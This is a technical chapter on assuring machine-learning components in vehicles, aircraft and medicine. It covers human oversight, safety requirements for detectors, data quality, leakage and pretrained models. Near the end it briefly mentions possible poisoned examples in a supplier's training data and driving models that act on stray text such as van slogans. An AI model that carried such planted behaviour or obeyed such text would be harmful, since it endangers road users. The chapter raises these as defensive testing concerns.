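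The NTSB called the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring that sets in when a system seldom fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Complacency can cancel out improvements to the technology. If a car fails ten times a year and the driver misses one failure in ten, one failure a year goes uncorrected. If engineers halve the failures but the driver then misses one in five, one a year still goes uncorrected.

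Uber later put a second person back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed a camera that alerts drivers who look away for several seconds. It also expanded training on distraction and emergency manoeuvres. Interface design can also help. According to *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, alerts cut takeover time by 65 per cent and head-up displays by 15 per cent, but neither would warn the shuttle's attendant about a pedestrian the system hasn't detected.

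### Advice that is usually right

A radiologist has more time than a test driver but can still rely too much on the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the best evidence that AI advice helps, Sweden's MASAI trial. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, but the trial did not measure deaths.

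Experiments with deliberate or known AI errors gave contrasting results. Sánchez describes the first two in the table, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the third, a randomised trial from 2025.

| Error | Participants | Score without the error | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong category suggested for a mammogram | 27 radiologists | 80% (least experienced), 82% (most experienced) | 20%, 46% |
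| AI failed to mark a cancer | 10 screening readers | 71% | 39% |
| Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT-4o in three of six cases | 44 physicians | 85% | 73% |

These figures don't predict error rates in a clinic. In the first experiment, the "AI" was fake and gave wrong advice in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than a real product would. The second used only 60 examinations, chosen to include many errors. The third is harder to dismiss, because the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI and could ignore the advice. If the harm occurred only in the three cases with errors, the physicians' scores on those cases fell by about 23 percentage points. Every participant had the training, so the trial didn't test whether it helped.

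Sánchez suggests that advice works best when it is easy to check. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This fits an earlier trial in which 50 physicians scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites more recent work with better results, especially where physicians had training or worked with the model as part of a team. But doctors who can't tell good advice from bad may reject good advice as well as accept bad advice, so adding a human check can make an accurate model's decisions worse.

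*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of AI recommendations do not consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Having clinicians record their own view before they see the AI's is more promising, but it needs testing.

### Whether unaided skill declines

People who rely on a system may do worse when it is unavailable. A Polish study that Sánchez reviews followed 19 experienced doctors who use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

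The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, also lower than before. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, so the drop may not reflect a rapid loss of skill.

A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

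| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance had changed significantly once the AI was removed. However, a fall to roughly 23 per cent is within the margin of error for the experienced doctors, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Skill loss is therefore a plausible risk, but not a firmly established one. Operators that rely on people as a fallback should schedule regular work without the AI and measure how well people do it.

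### Remote assistance

A remote assistant answers questions that a shuttle can't settle alone, such as whether it may drive round a parked lorry. Assistants can't prevent a collision a second away, because they first have to open the video and understand the scene. The shuttle therefore has to remain safe while it waits. The assistant also needs the right view. To confirm that nobody is lying under the shuttle, for example, they need a camera there or a colleague who can go and look.

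How long a shuttle waits for help depends on staffing. Suppose each shuttle requests help once per hour of driving and each request takes three minutes, on average. If requests come at random and vary widely in length, one assistant with ten shuttles is busy a little under half the time, and a shuttle waits about two minutes for an answer. If two assistants share twenty shuttles, each is about as busy, but the wait falls to about 40 seconds.

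Requests don't always come at random, though. If a power cut turns off the town's traffic lights and all twenty shuttles send requests at once, the last waits about 27 minutes, perhaps in front of the hospital. The company should plan staffing for such an event or have drivers nearby who can move the shuttles.

### Does oversight protect people or shift the blame?

Supporters of human oversight can point to MASAI, in which radiologists working with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. Critics see the supervisor mainly as someone for the company to blame, and the Tempe investigation gives them some support. The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named the driver's failure to monitor as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors. Yet it also found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Sánchez points out that doctors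 may be liable both for following wrong advice and for rejecting correct advice.

The evidence favours the supporters where a person has time and can check the output easily, as in breast screening. It is weaker for having a person approve each action. The nearest test is the ChatGPT-4o trial, which suggests that approvers will let many errors through unless they work out the answer themselves. The critics are mostly right about supervising a fast system, because the role demands constant attention to something that rarely goes wrong. Remote assistants can get a stopped vehicle moving, but they should not be counted as a safeguard against collisions.

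Removing the person from real-time decisions can be the better choice if the system performs well enough alone. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, an AI that screened for eye disease without a specialist's review detected 87 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 91 per cent of patients without it. People still need to review results across many patients. Hundreds of American hospitals were using a model that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays. They found that it had missed two-thirds of cases and that 88 per cent of its alerts were false, which doctors who saw one alert at a time could not have worked out.

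The company can measure how often its attendants stop the shuttle when it fails to brake. On a test track, after hours of uneventful driving, the shuttle would head for a dummy without braking. The hazard analysis should assume that attendants will stop the shuttle in time no more often than they do in these surprise trials.

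## Writing safety requirements for the learned component

Monitors and attendants catch only some of a detector's mistakes, so the team must also specify how well the detector itself must perform. A rule such as "stop at every stop sign" is little help to the people training a network, who work with images and scores. Someone has to translate the rule into those terms, and much of its meaning can be lost.

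*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the University of York's method into six stages: setting the scope, writing the requirements, preparing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. The team may return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem, and each stage supplies part of the safety case. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists uses in a satellite wildfire alert, an emergency braking system and a program that advises on treating sepsis. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through a similar object detector under the car industry's specification.

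### From the car to the component

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the first two stages with a car that must obey stop signs. A camera supplies a stream of frames, a detector marks any signs in each frame, and a separate component uses the results from many frames to decide whether to brake.

In the first stage, the team works out what the detector has to contribute, whatever technology it uses. The team first decides how many missed signs are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. If the maker accepts one missed sign every 100,000 miles, and the car encounters 50 stop signs every 1,000 miles, the car can miss at most one sign in 5,000.

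The team also needs to specify a detection distance. At 30 mph the car covers 13.4 metres a second. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared takes 45 metres and a one-second delay adds 13, so the decision component has to trigger braking at least 58 metres before the sign. A detector that starts finding signs at 80 metres has 22 metres, or about 1.6 seconds, to give the decision component enough evidence to act.

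From this kind of analysis, Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements.

| Requirement on the detector | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames where it is within 80 metres | The car enters a junction without stopping |
| Report a stop sign that does not exist in less than 1% of frames | The car stops needlessly and another vehicle hits it from behind |
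| Place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position | The car obeys a sign meant for another road |

These figures depend on the rest of the car. At 10 frames a second, a 1 per cent false detection rate would produce a false detection every ten seconds, so the decision component must ignore brief detections. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the detector may need to do less if a conventional component, such as a map of known stop signs, provides a backup.

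### From the component to the model

The second stage turns these requirements into something developers can measure on a model. A detector marks each sign with a box on the image, not with a position in metres, so Paterson and colleagues replace all three requirements with one: the mean average precision for stop signs shall be at least 0.90. Mean average precision is calculated from several simpler measures.

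| Metric | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Recall | The share of real signs that the detector finds |
| Precision | The share of its detections that are real signs |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | The area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover |
| Average precision | Precision averaged over all levels of recall |
| Mean average precision (mAP) | The mean of the average precision for each type of object |

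If a true box is 40 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but shifted 10 pixels to one side, the boxes overlap on 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Testers often count a detection as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

Average precision is calculated by starting with only the detector's most confident boxes and gradually accepting less confident ones. This raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and a perfect detector scores 1. Because stop signs are the only type of object, mAP is the same as average precision.

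AMLAS calls for both performance and robustness requirements. The 0.90 is a performance requirement. A robustness requirement specifies the conditions under which the model must achieve that figure. Paterson and colleagues set out these conditions in a table.

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
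| Obscured | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | None, minor, severe |

The table has 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, some of which will never occur. The team still has to define the terms in the table. If "high" fog hides everything beyond 50 metres, no camera can detect a sign 80 metres away, and the car must slow down or stay off the road. The team should also say whether 0.90 applies to each level or to the average, because a model that scores 0.95 in the first three levels of fog and 0.75 in the worst would meet the requirement only on average.

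### Missing the same sign in every frame

At 30 mph and 10 frames a second, the car takes six seconds to cover the last 80 metres to a stop sign and records about 60 frames of it. Two detectors could each find signs in 95 per cent of those frames. One misses three scattered frames of every sign, which does no harm. The other finds nineteen signs out of twenty in every frame but misses the twentieth completely, so the car drives through one stop sign in twenty, which is 250 times the limit of one in 5,000.

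The words "any stop sign" could mean that a detector must reach 95 per cent on each sign separately, which would rule out the second detector. But a tester with a folder of labelled images will probably calculate one percentage for the whole folder.

Test drives can make the result even more misleading. A car that brakes gently for the signs it recognises takes longer to reach them, so it records about 93 frames of each, compared with 60 of a sign it misses. The detector could then miss one sign in 14 completely and still pass.

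The team therefore needs a limit per sign as well as per frame. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives both for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety analysis allows a 1 in 5,000 chance of missing the sign. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six, so it fails if the network misses seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of failure is

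P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. The result reaches 1 in 5,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, which brings the chance down to about 1 in 20,000. A network that misses one image in ten can thus meet a strict target per sign, as long as its misses are independent.

In practice, successive images of a sign are not independent, because they look much alike. If one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network never recognises it, the system misses at least one sign in 1,000, which is five times the limit, but recall per image falls by only about 0.1 percentage points. Pai acknowledges this dependence and uses the formula only to set the requirements. He wants testers to check them, including the per-sign requirement, on images that are not independent.

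False detections need the same treatment. If they were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce them from one every ten seconds to roughly one every 28 hours. But a red advertising board may cause false detections in frame after frame, so the team should also limit needless stops per 1,000 miles.

A limit per object is harder to test. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) required that a detector miss a pedestrian in at most one in five frames of a sequence, but they lacked the software to check this. A team should work out how to test a requirement before agreeing to it.

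### What a single score can hide

Combining three requirements into one score lets good results on one make up for bad results on another. The hypothetical detectors below are tested on 10,000 frames with a stop sign and 1,000 without, and a detection counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

| Signs found | False detections in empty frames | Other error | mAP | Requirement breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
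| 92% | None | None | At least 0.92 | 95% of frames |
| 99% | 5% | None | At least 0.96 | Under 1% false detections |
| 97% | None | Every box is 20% too narrow and too short | At least 0.97 | Position within 1.2 metres |

All three pass the 0.90 test. The second passes because its 50 false detections are few compared with its 9,900 correct ones, but most frames on a real road contain no stop sign.

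The third detector's boxes have an IoU of 0.64, so they count as correct. But if the car judges distance from a sign's apparent size, it will place a sign 60 metres away at 75 metres, an error of 15 metres. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to show that a box that fails the metric also breaches the 1.2-metre limit. For safety, it matters more that every box that breaches the limit also fails the metric.

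An average can also hide poor performance in the cases that matter most. Gauerhof and colleagues measured a miss rate of 29 per cent for all pedestrians, but 47 per cent for those who appeared smallest in the image. These are mostly the people furthest away, whom a car must detect early to brake gently.

Errors also differ in how much harm they can cause. Hawkins and colleagues compare misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 with misreading it as 70. The second mistake is much more dangerous, but both have the same weight in a plain count of errors.

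mAP is therefore more suitable for comparing candidate models than for deciding whether one is safe. Each safety requirement should have its own metric and threshold. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a camera that finds lane markings on a highway. It requires recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995, and limits how many consecutive frames an error may last.

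Some of their thresholds need better justification. They calculate that the model should be right at least 97.3 per cent of the time, then settle on 88.9 per cent, citing test results and other protections in the car. The lower threshold allows about four times as many errors. A reviewer should ask for evidence that the other protections can handle the extra errors.

Their format for writing requirements is useful, though. Each requirement states the context, the metric, the threshold, the number of frames and the permitted probability of failure. A stop-sign requirement might read: "In daylight and no more than medium rain, the detector shall find each stop sign on the planned path in at least 6 of the 12 frames recorded between 80 and 64 metres away, failing for no more than one sign in 5,000." At 30 mph, the car would still have 6 metres left before it had to decide to brake. The team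 would calculate separately how many signs it must test to demonstrate such a low failure rate.

Shahbeigi and colleagues also depart from AMLAS by attaching each performance requirement to a part of the operational design domain, such as sunny weather, and adding parts until they cover the whole domain. This makes poor performance in rain harder to overlook when performance in sunshine is good.

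### Checking the requirements before training

Hawkins and colleagues describe two common ways to check the requirements, which are expert review and simulation.

Reviewers should repeat the calculations behind a requirement as well as read its wording. Gauerhof and colleagues, for example, set their detection distance at 50 metres, which they gave as the stopping distance of a car that is travelling at 60 km/h and loses 20 km/h every second. That car would stop in three seconds at an average of 30 km/h, so it would travel only 25 metres. The requirement may still be sensible, since the car needs time to recognise the pedestrian, but the stated reason doesn't support it. Anyone who later used the same reasoning to set the distance for a higher speed limit could get it wrong.

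For the simulation, the team builds a stand-in detector that only just meets the requirements. A few lines of code read each sign's true position from the simulator, then add as many errors as the requirements allow. A detector that performed better than required would be less useful, because it could make weak requirements look adequate.

The team should also arrange the errors in the worst permitted pattern. The simulated car stops at every sign if the stand-in scatters its missed frames, but drives into the junction if the same number of misses all fall on one sign. The team then discovers the flaw before anyone has trained a network. Placing each sign 1.2 metres too far away might make the car stop beyond the line, perhaps on a pedestrian crossing.

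*Perception contracts* are a mathematical version of this test. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), a contract specifies, for each true state of the system, the set of outputs that the perception component may produce. For a sign 60 metres away, it might allow any reported distance from 58.8 to 61.2 metres. Engineers check this requirement by proving that the car stays safe whichever of these outputs it receives. They also have to check the real detector by showing that its outputs stay within the set, at least in a defined part of the environment.

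Simulation can also reveal conditions that the team forgot to mention. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, searched for failures in a simulated braking system by varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. The failures included cases with small children, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather. After a failure, the team can improve the system, refine the requirement or narrow the operational design domain. Narrowing the domain is often the easiest option to carry out and to misuse. For example, a company can reasonably exclude fog if its shuttle can detect it, but it can't reasonably exclude children if the shuttle runs in a town.

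### When there is no agreed right answer

People can label the correct output for a task like detecting a stop sign, but many other tasks have no single correct output. A shuttle behind a parked lorry could wait or pull out, and both might be reasonable. If developers scored its planner by how often it matched a human driver, they would count a safe wait as an error whenever the driver had pulled out, and they would learn little about how dangerous the planner's real errors were.

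The AI Clinician recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Paterson and colleagues report that defining its safety requirements was very hard because both the illness and the hospital setting are so uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers worked together to define unsafe treatment scenarios and determine how the model's output could contribute to them.

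With this approach, experts don't have to agree on the best dose. They can often agree that an action is dangerous even when they disagree about what to do instead. For the shuttle, a requirement might forbid pulling out unless the road ahead will stay clear for eight seconds. However, a planner could satisfy that rule by always waiting, and a medical system could avoid causing overdoses by never recommending a drug. The team therefore has to pair each forbidden action with a requirement to act when waiting becomes dangerous. Requirements to act are harder to write because, for example, doctors may disagree about when a treatment is overdue.

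Cancer screening falls in between, because later tests can often show whether the AI was right. Hawkins and colleagues suggest setting acceptable rates of correct and false alarms, considering how well human experts do the same task and how closely a clinician will check the result. If no later test can confirm whether the AI's advice was right, the team should require the advice to stay within limits that clinicians accept, and should not present agreement with one doctor's choices as proof of safety.

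## Preparing the data and training the model

A learned component's training examples are in practice its specification, so the team writes requirements for the data as well as the model. The team reviews and versions these requirements as it would requirements for code.

### From the system's conditions to the component's inputs

The team first works out which inputs the component will receive. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) separates the conditions in the world, such as fog, from the form of the data, such as an image's resolution. The two are linked. Suppose a stop sign is 0.75 metres wide and the camera's focal length is 1,200 pixels. At 80 metres, the sign is 0.75 × 1,200 ÷ 80 ≈ 11 pixels wide in the image. If the software halves the image's width before passing it to the network, the sign is less than 6 pixels wide. The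 data must then include many signs that small, or the car needs a better camera.

Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) describe a procedure for this derivation. Developers select which of the system's operating conditions matter to the component's function. They convert each one into a quantity the component receives, then add sensor effects. They also search standards, existing data sets and a diagram of the objects involved for anything they have missed, and experts review the result.

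One example is a collision-avoidance system modelled on ACAS X. The system works between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, but the network that advises climbing or descending needs only the difference in height between two aircraft. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network looks 60 seconds ahead, so the data have to cover height differences of up to 10,000 feet in either direction.

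Werner and colleagues list 16 attributes for turning advice, while an earlier list from MLEAP, a European research project, has six. The earlier list leaves out the type of aircraft, so its data could include helicopters. It also leaves out how fast the aircraft can turn, so the advice might be impossible to follow.

The longer list assumes that pilots react instantly. If a pilot takes five seconds to react, two aircraft closing at 10,000 feet per minute get about 830 feet closer in that time, so a network trained on that assumption may warn too late. Werner and colleagues also include a column for how often each value occurs, but for most attributes they leave it blank until developers have collected the data. If developers fill it in from the same data, a later check that the data match the column cannot fail, so they should take the frequencies from another source, such as radar records.

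### Four properties to check

AMLAS, the York method, asks for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The requirements below are those of Paterson and colleagues for the stop-sign detector.

| Property | Requirement | Possible check | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those from the car's camera and show only UK road signs | Compare resolution, colour and blur with the car's own images | A sharper lens makes distant signs clearer than they will be in service |
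| Completeness | Samples cover each viable combination of weather, light, obstruction and damage | Count the images for each combination | No damaged signs in heavy rain |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | Relabel a random sample | Labellers box only the visible half |
| Balance | Equal numbers of each sign in the Highway Code | Count the signs of each type | Speed limits far outnumber rarer signs |

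To improve the balance, Paterson and colleagues merge the rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs. Merging is safe only if the car should respond to all those warnings the same way. If balancing the classes makes stop signs far more common in the training data than on the road, the detector may report stop signs that aren't there, so the team should measure false detections on ordinary drives.

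Completeness is the hardest property to achieve. The sign detector's robustness table has 1,728 combinations, so 70,000 training images would provide about 40 for each if they were spread evenly. But if 1 per cent of images show heavy rain, 1 per cent thick fog and 10 per cent darkness, and the three are independent, only one image in 100,000 shows all three. In its 2024 guidance, EASA suggests dividing the input domain into cells and counting the data in each. It also asks developers to evaluate the trained model on every pair of parameters. The sign detector has only 183 pairs of levels, but testing pairs can miss problems that need three conditions at once. Paterson and colleagues give a partly hidden sign in fog and low light as an especially hard case.

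EASA wants the verification data, which it calls test data, to be complete and representative. Paterson and colleagues want additional difficult cases and do not require balance or completeness. A team can follow both by reporting results for each condition separately. Suppose half the verification images show fog, and the detector is wrong on 10 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. The error rate across all the images is 5.5 per cent, but if only 2 per cent of driving is in fog, the expected rate on the road is about 1.2 per cent.

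### The dataset lifecycle and the W-shaped process

ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI, sets out a separate lifecycle for data. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the lifecycle's goal as finding shortcomings in a dataset that could affect safety and proposing countermeasures. The steps below follow the specification's table of contents, with inputs and outputs that would suit the sign detector.

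| Step | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Safety analysis | Hazards and known weaknesses of detectors | A list of data faults that could lead to a missed sign |
| Requirements | That list and the detector's safety requirements | Measurable limits, such as at least 500 damaged signs in rain |
| Design | The limits | A plan for routes, cameras, labelling rules and data splits |
| Implementation | The plan | Labelled images and a log of all processing |
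| Verification | The images and the limits | A report on which limits the data meet |
| Validation | The images and the intended use | A judgement on whether the data suit real roads |
| Maintenance | New signs, new cameras and reported errors | A new version, with reasons for each change |

The safety analysis continues through the later steps. For example, if labellers cannot agree on what counts as a damaged sign, the team has found a new data fault and must revise the requirements.

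EASA's W-shaped process covers the model as well as the data. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which descends from requirements to code and then rises through testing. The W joins two Vs because developers verify the model once after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer.

| Step | Takes in | Produces and records |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | System requirements and operating domain | The component's requirements, input domain and data quality requirements |
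| Data management | Those requirements and the raw data | Training, validation and test data, traceable to their sources |
| Learning management | The component's requirements | The type of model, training method and acceptable performance |
| Training | Training and validation data | A trained model, its training curves and validation scores |
| Learning verification | The trained model and test data | Measured performance, stability and robustness |
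| Implementation | A description of the verified model | A version for the aircraft's computer, and a record of each conversion |
| Second verification | That version and the test data | A comparison with the trained model that explains any differences |
| Final review | All the records | Confirmation that the data cover the domain and the checks are complete |

The second verification matters because even a small numerical change can push a borderline detection below the threshold. If developers shrink the model in a way that alters its behaviour, for instance by storing its weights less precisely, EASA wants them to treat the change as part of training and verify the result at that stage too.

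### Label errors and leakage

Wrong labels in test data can make a safety target impossible to check. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that on average at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. The sign detector is allowed to miss only one sign in 5,000, or 0.02 per cent, and nobody could tell whether it met that limit if its test labels were wrong that often.

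People should therefore review every case where the detector and the label disagree. They should also relabel a random sample, because the detector and the label may agree and both be wrong. If 300 randomly chosen labels contain no errors, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about one in 100. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 5,000 would take about 15,000 labels with no errors.

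Consistent labelling mistakes do more damage than scattered ones. If labellers always skip half-hidden signs, the detector learns to ignore them, and verification doesn't catch the misses because its labels omit the same signs. Labelling software can make consistent mistakes too. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports that labelling platforms now use large pretrained models such as SAM 2 to outline objects, with people checking complex scenes. If one such model labels both the training and the verification data, its consistent errors appear in both and create a common-cause failure.

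Leakage happens when information from the verification data reaches the developers or the training process. EASA requires that the test data share no data points with the training or validation data, but this rule is too weak for video. A car records about 60 frames as it approaches a sign. If the team puts a random tenth of all frames in the verification data, almost every sign in it will also appear in the training data, in a frame taken a fraction of a second earlier or later. The detector can then score well by memorizing particular signs. To prevent this, the team should put all images of the same place in the same dataset, including those from different days, and split the data before making any altered copies. For medical images, the team should do the same with all images of one patient.

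### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

Even carefully separated training and test sets can share a false clue. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported one in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained networks on X-rays from two American institutions. About 34 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could therefore score well by recognising where an image came from. A separate network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9 per cent of images, helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place beside patients.

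A pneumonia-detection network's score is the chance that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. One network scored 0.93 on new images from the two institutions that supplied its training images, but 0.82 on images from Indiana University. Ranking the first set by institution alone scored 0.86.

The drop alone does not prove that the network used the false clue, because Indiana's patients may have differed in other ways. A further experiment gives much stronger evidence that it did. When Zech and colleagues gave both institutions the same pneumonia rate, the network did about equally well at those institutions and in Indiana. When they made one institution's rate ten times the other's, the network's score rose at the two institutions but not in Indiana.

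Other teams can run the same checks by training a second network to guess the source of each image, equalising the share of positive cases between sources, and keeping one whole hospital out of training. The shuttle's developers should do the same with cameras and towns, especially if most of their images of pedestrians come from one camera and most of their images of empty streets come from another.

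### Rare cases and synthetic data

If one training image in 2,000 shows a wheelchair user, a set of 70,000 contains only 35 such images. Copying each one a hundred times gives them more weight in training but adds no new wheelchairs, clothes or backgrounds. To add variety, the team can invite wheelchair users to be filmed on a closed track, search recordings from its fleet, or generate images by computer.

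Abbaspour and colleagues describe the fleet method as a "data flywheel", in which developers find likely errors, relabel those images and retrain the model. Waymo, for example, uses a separate "critic" model to pick out poor driving from more than 100 million miles. If the detector and the critic both miss a pedestrian, developers will not know to relabel the image, so they should also compare the detector's results with those of a different sensor.

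Synthetic images can help with cases that are too rare or dangerous to film. Paterson and colleagues use them to make up for a shortage of heavy-rain examples. Early experiments showed that images from video games can help train networks for real roads. In *Playing for Data* (2016), Richter, Vineet and colleagues trained a network to label each part of a street scene. With game images and a third of the real training set, it outperformed a network trained on the whole real set. In *Driving in the Matrix* (2017), Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues found that a detector trained on 50,000 game images was better at detecting real cars than one trained on about 3,000 real images from other cities. A detector trained on 10,000 game images was worse than the one trained on real images.

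A synthetic image was therefore useful, but less so than a real one. Those experiments also tested ordinary street scenes, not the rare conditions for which developers most need synthetic data. Newer tools such as NVIDIA's Cosmos generate detailed driving scenes, but a scene that looks real to a person can still omit effects such as spray smearing light across a lens.

The team should keep its few real images of heavy rain for verification, then compare detectors trained with and without the synthetic rain. A detector that finds 95 per cent of signs in synthetic rain but only 80 per cent in real rain has partly learned patterns specific to the simulator. EASA likewise prefers real test data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as for conditions beyond an aircraft's normal flight limits. It makes an exception for models that imitate an existing simulation, because the simulation's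 outputs are the correct answers.

### Recording the training

To reproduce a model, another engineer needs the exact versions of the data and code, the model's structure and starting weights, the training settings, the random seeds, and the software and hardware. EASA also asks for the training curves, which show how the error fell, and a record of any later changes to the model. Paterson and colleagues also include the reasons for each choice in the record. In their example, the sign detector starts from the weights of a network built for a self-driving truck, because the developers believe the two vehicles encounter similar scenes. An assessor who reads this reason in the log can ask whether the truck's higher camera matters.

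Even with all these records, two runs may differ slightly because processors working in parallel can add numbers in a different order. The team should therefore train the same design several times. If five runs score between 0.905 and 0.921, a single score of 0.918 from a new design does not show that it is better. If several models meet every requirement, Paterson and colleagues suggest plotting missed signs against false detections and choosing from the models that no other model beats on both.

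### What generalisation bounds can promise

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. EASA asks applicants to provide one, and gives this classic example:

gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ n].

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that an unlucky sample makes the bound fail. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of examples that models of that type could label in every possible way.

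For a simple model with d = 10, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is below about 3 percentage points. For a network with d = 1 million and 10 million examples, the bound is about 55 points, which is too loose to be useful. Reducing the bound to 1 point would take more than 120 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large networks are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data. Large networks often have a much smaller gap in practice, but the formula cannot show that a particular network will.

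Developers can get a tighter bound from data that played no part in training, because the bound then doesn't depend on the model's size. With 10,000 independent test examples and δ = 0.05, a standard bound puts the true error rate at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. That is still 60 times the sign detector's limit of 0.02 per cent, although other calculations give tighter bounds when errors are rare. Ten thousand frames of 170 signs also provide far fewer than 10,000 independent examples. Both bounds assume that the examples come from the same distribution as the data in service. Both also concern the average error, so neither rules out a detector that always misses wheelchair users.

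### Building on a pretrained model

Many developers now start from a general-purpose model that another company has trained. Vision-language-action models, the most ambitious kind used in vehicles and robots, turn camera images and often written instructions into a movement or a driving path. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) trained an early one, *OpenVLA*, on about 970,000 robot demonstrations from a public collection. But they built it on Meta's language model Llama 2, whose training data Meta has not published. A team using such a model can examine only part of its training data.

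| Question | What the team can still do |
|---|---|
| Are the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced? | Check its own training data, but not the original data |
| Are the verification data independent? | Record new data after the original training ended, and keep them private |
| Does the model meet its requirements? | Test it in each part of the input domain |
| Can someone reproduce the model? | Repeat the team's own training from a saved copy of the original weights |
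| Did someone plant harmful examples in the original data? | Search for suspicious behaviour, without being able to rule it out |

Under EASA's 2024 guidance, an applicant that uses a bought-in model unchanged must compare the model's intended use and input domain with its own, and prepare its own test data. It may rely on the supplier's documents for the training records. If those are inadequate, the applicant must meet the requirements itself, which may be impossible without the original data. If the applicant trains the model further, the full data and training process applies to the new training. Developers often freeze the network's early layers, which detect simple features such as edges, and retrain the later ones.

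EASA also wants applicants to deactivate functions they do not need. This makes sense for a software library, but applicants cannot simply switch off a large network's ability to read posters, because no separate block of weights handles it. If a driving model can follow written instructions, testers should check whether it also acts on irrelevant text it sees on the road, such as a slogan on a passing van.

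Developers now adapt these models with their own driving data, and some add labels that link what the car's sensors detected to what the car did. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's open set of "teacher" models intended for building driving systems that reason about a scene. A written explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake, but it does not prove that the model chose its path for the stated reason.

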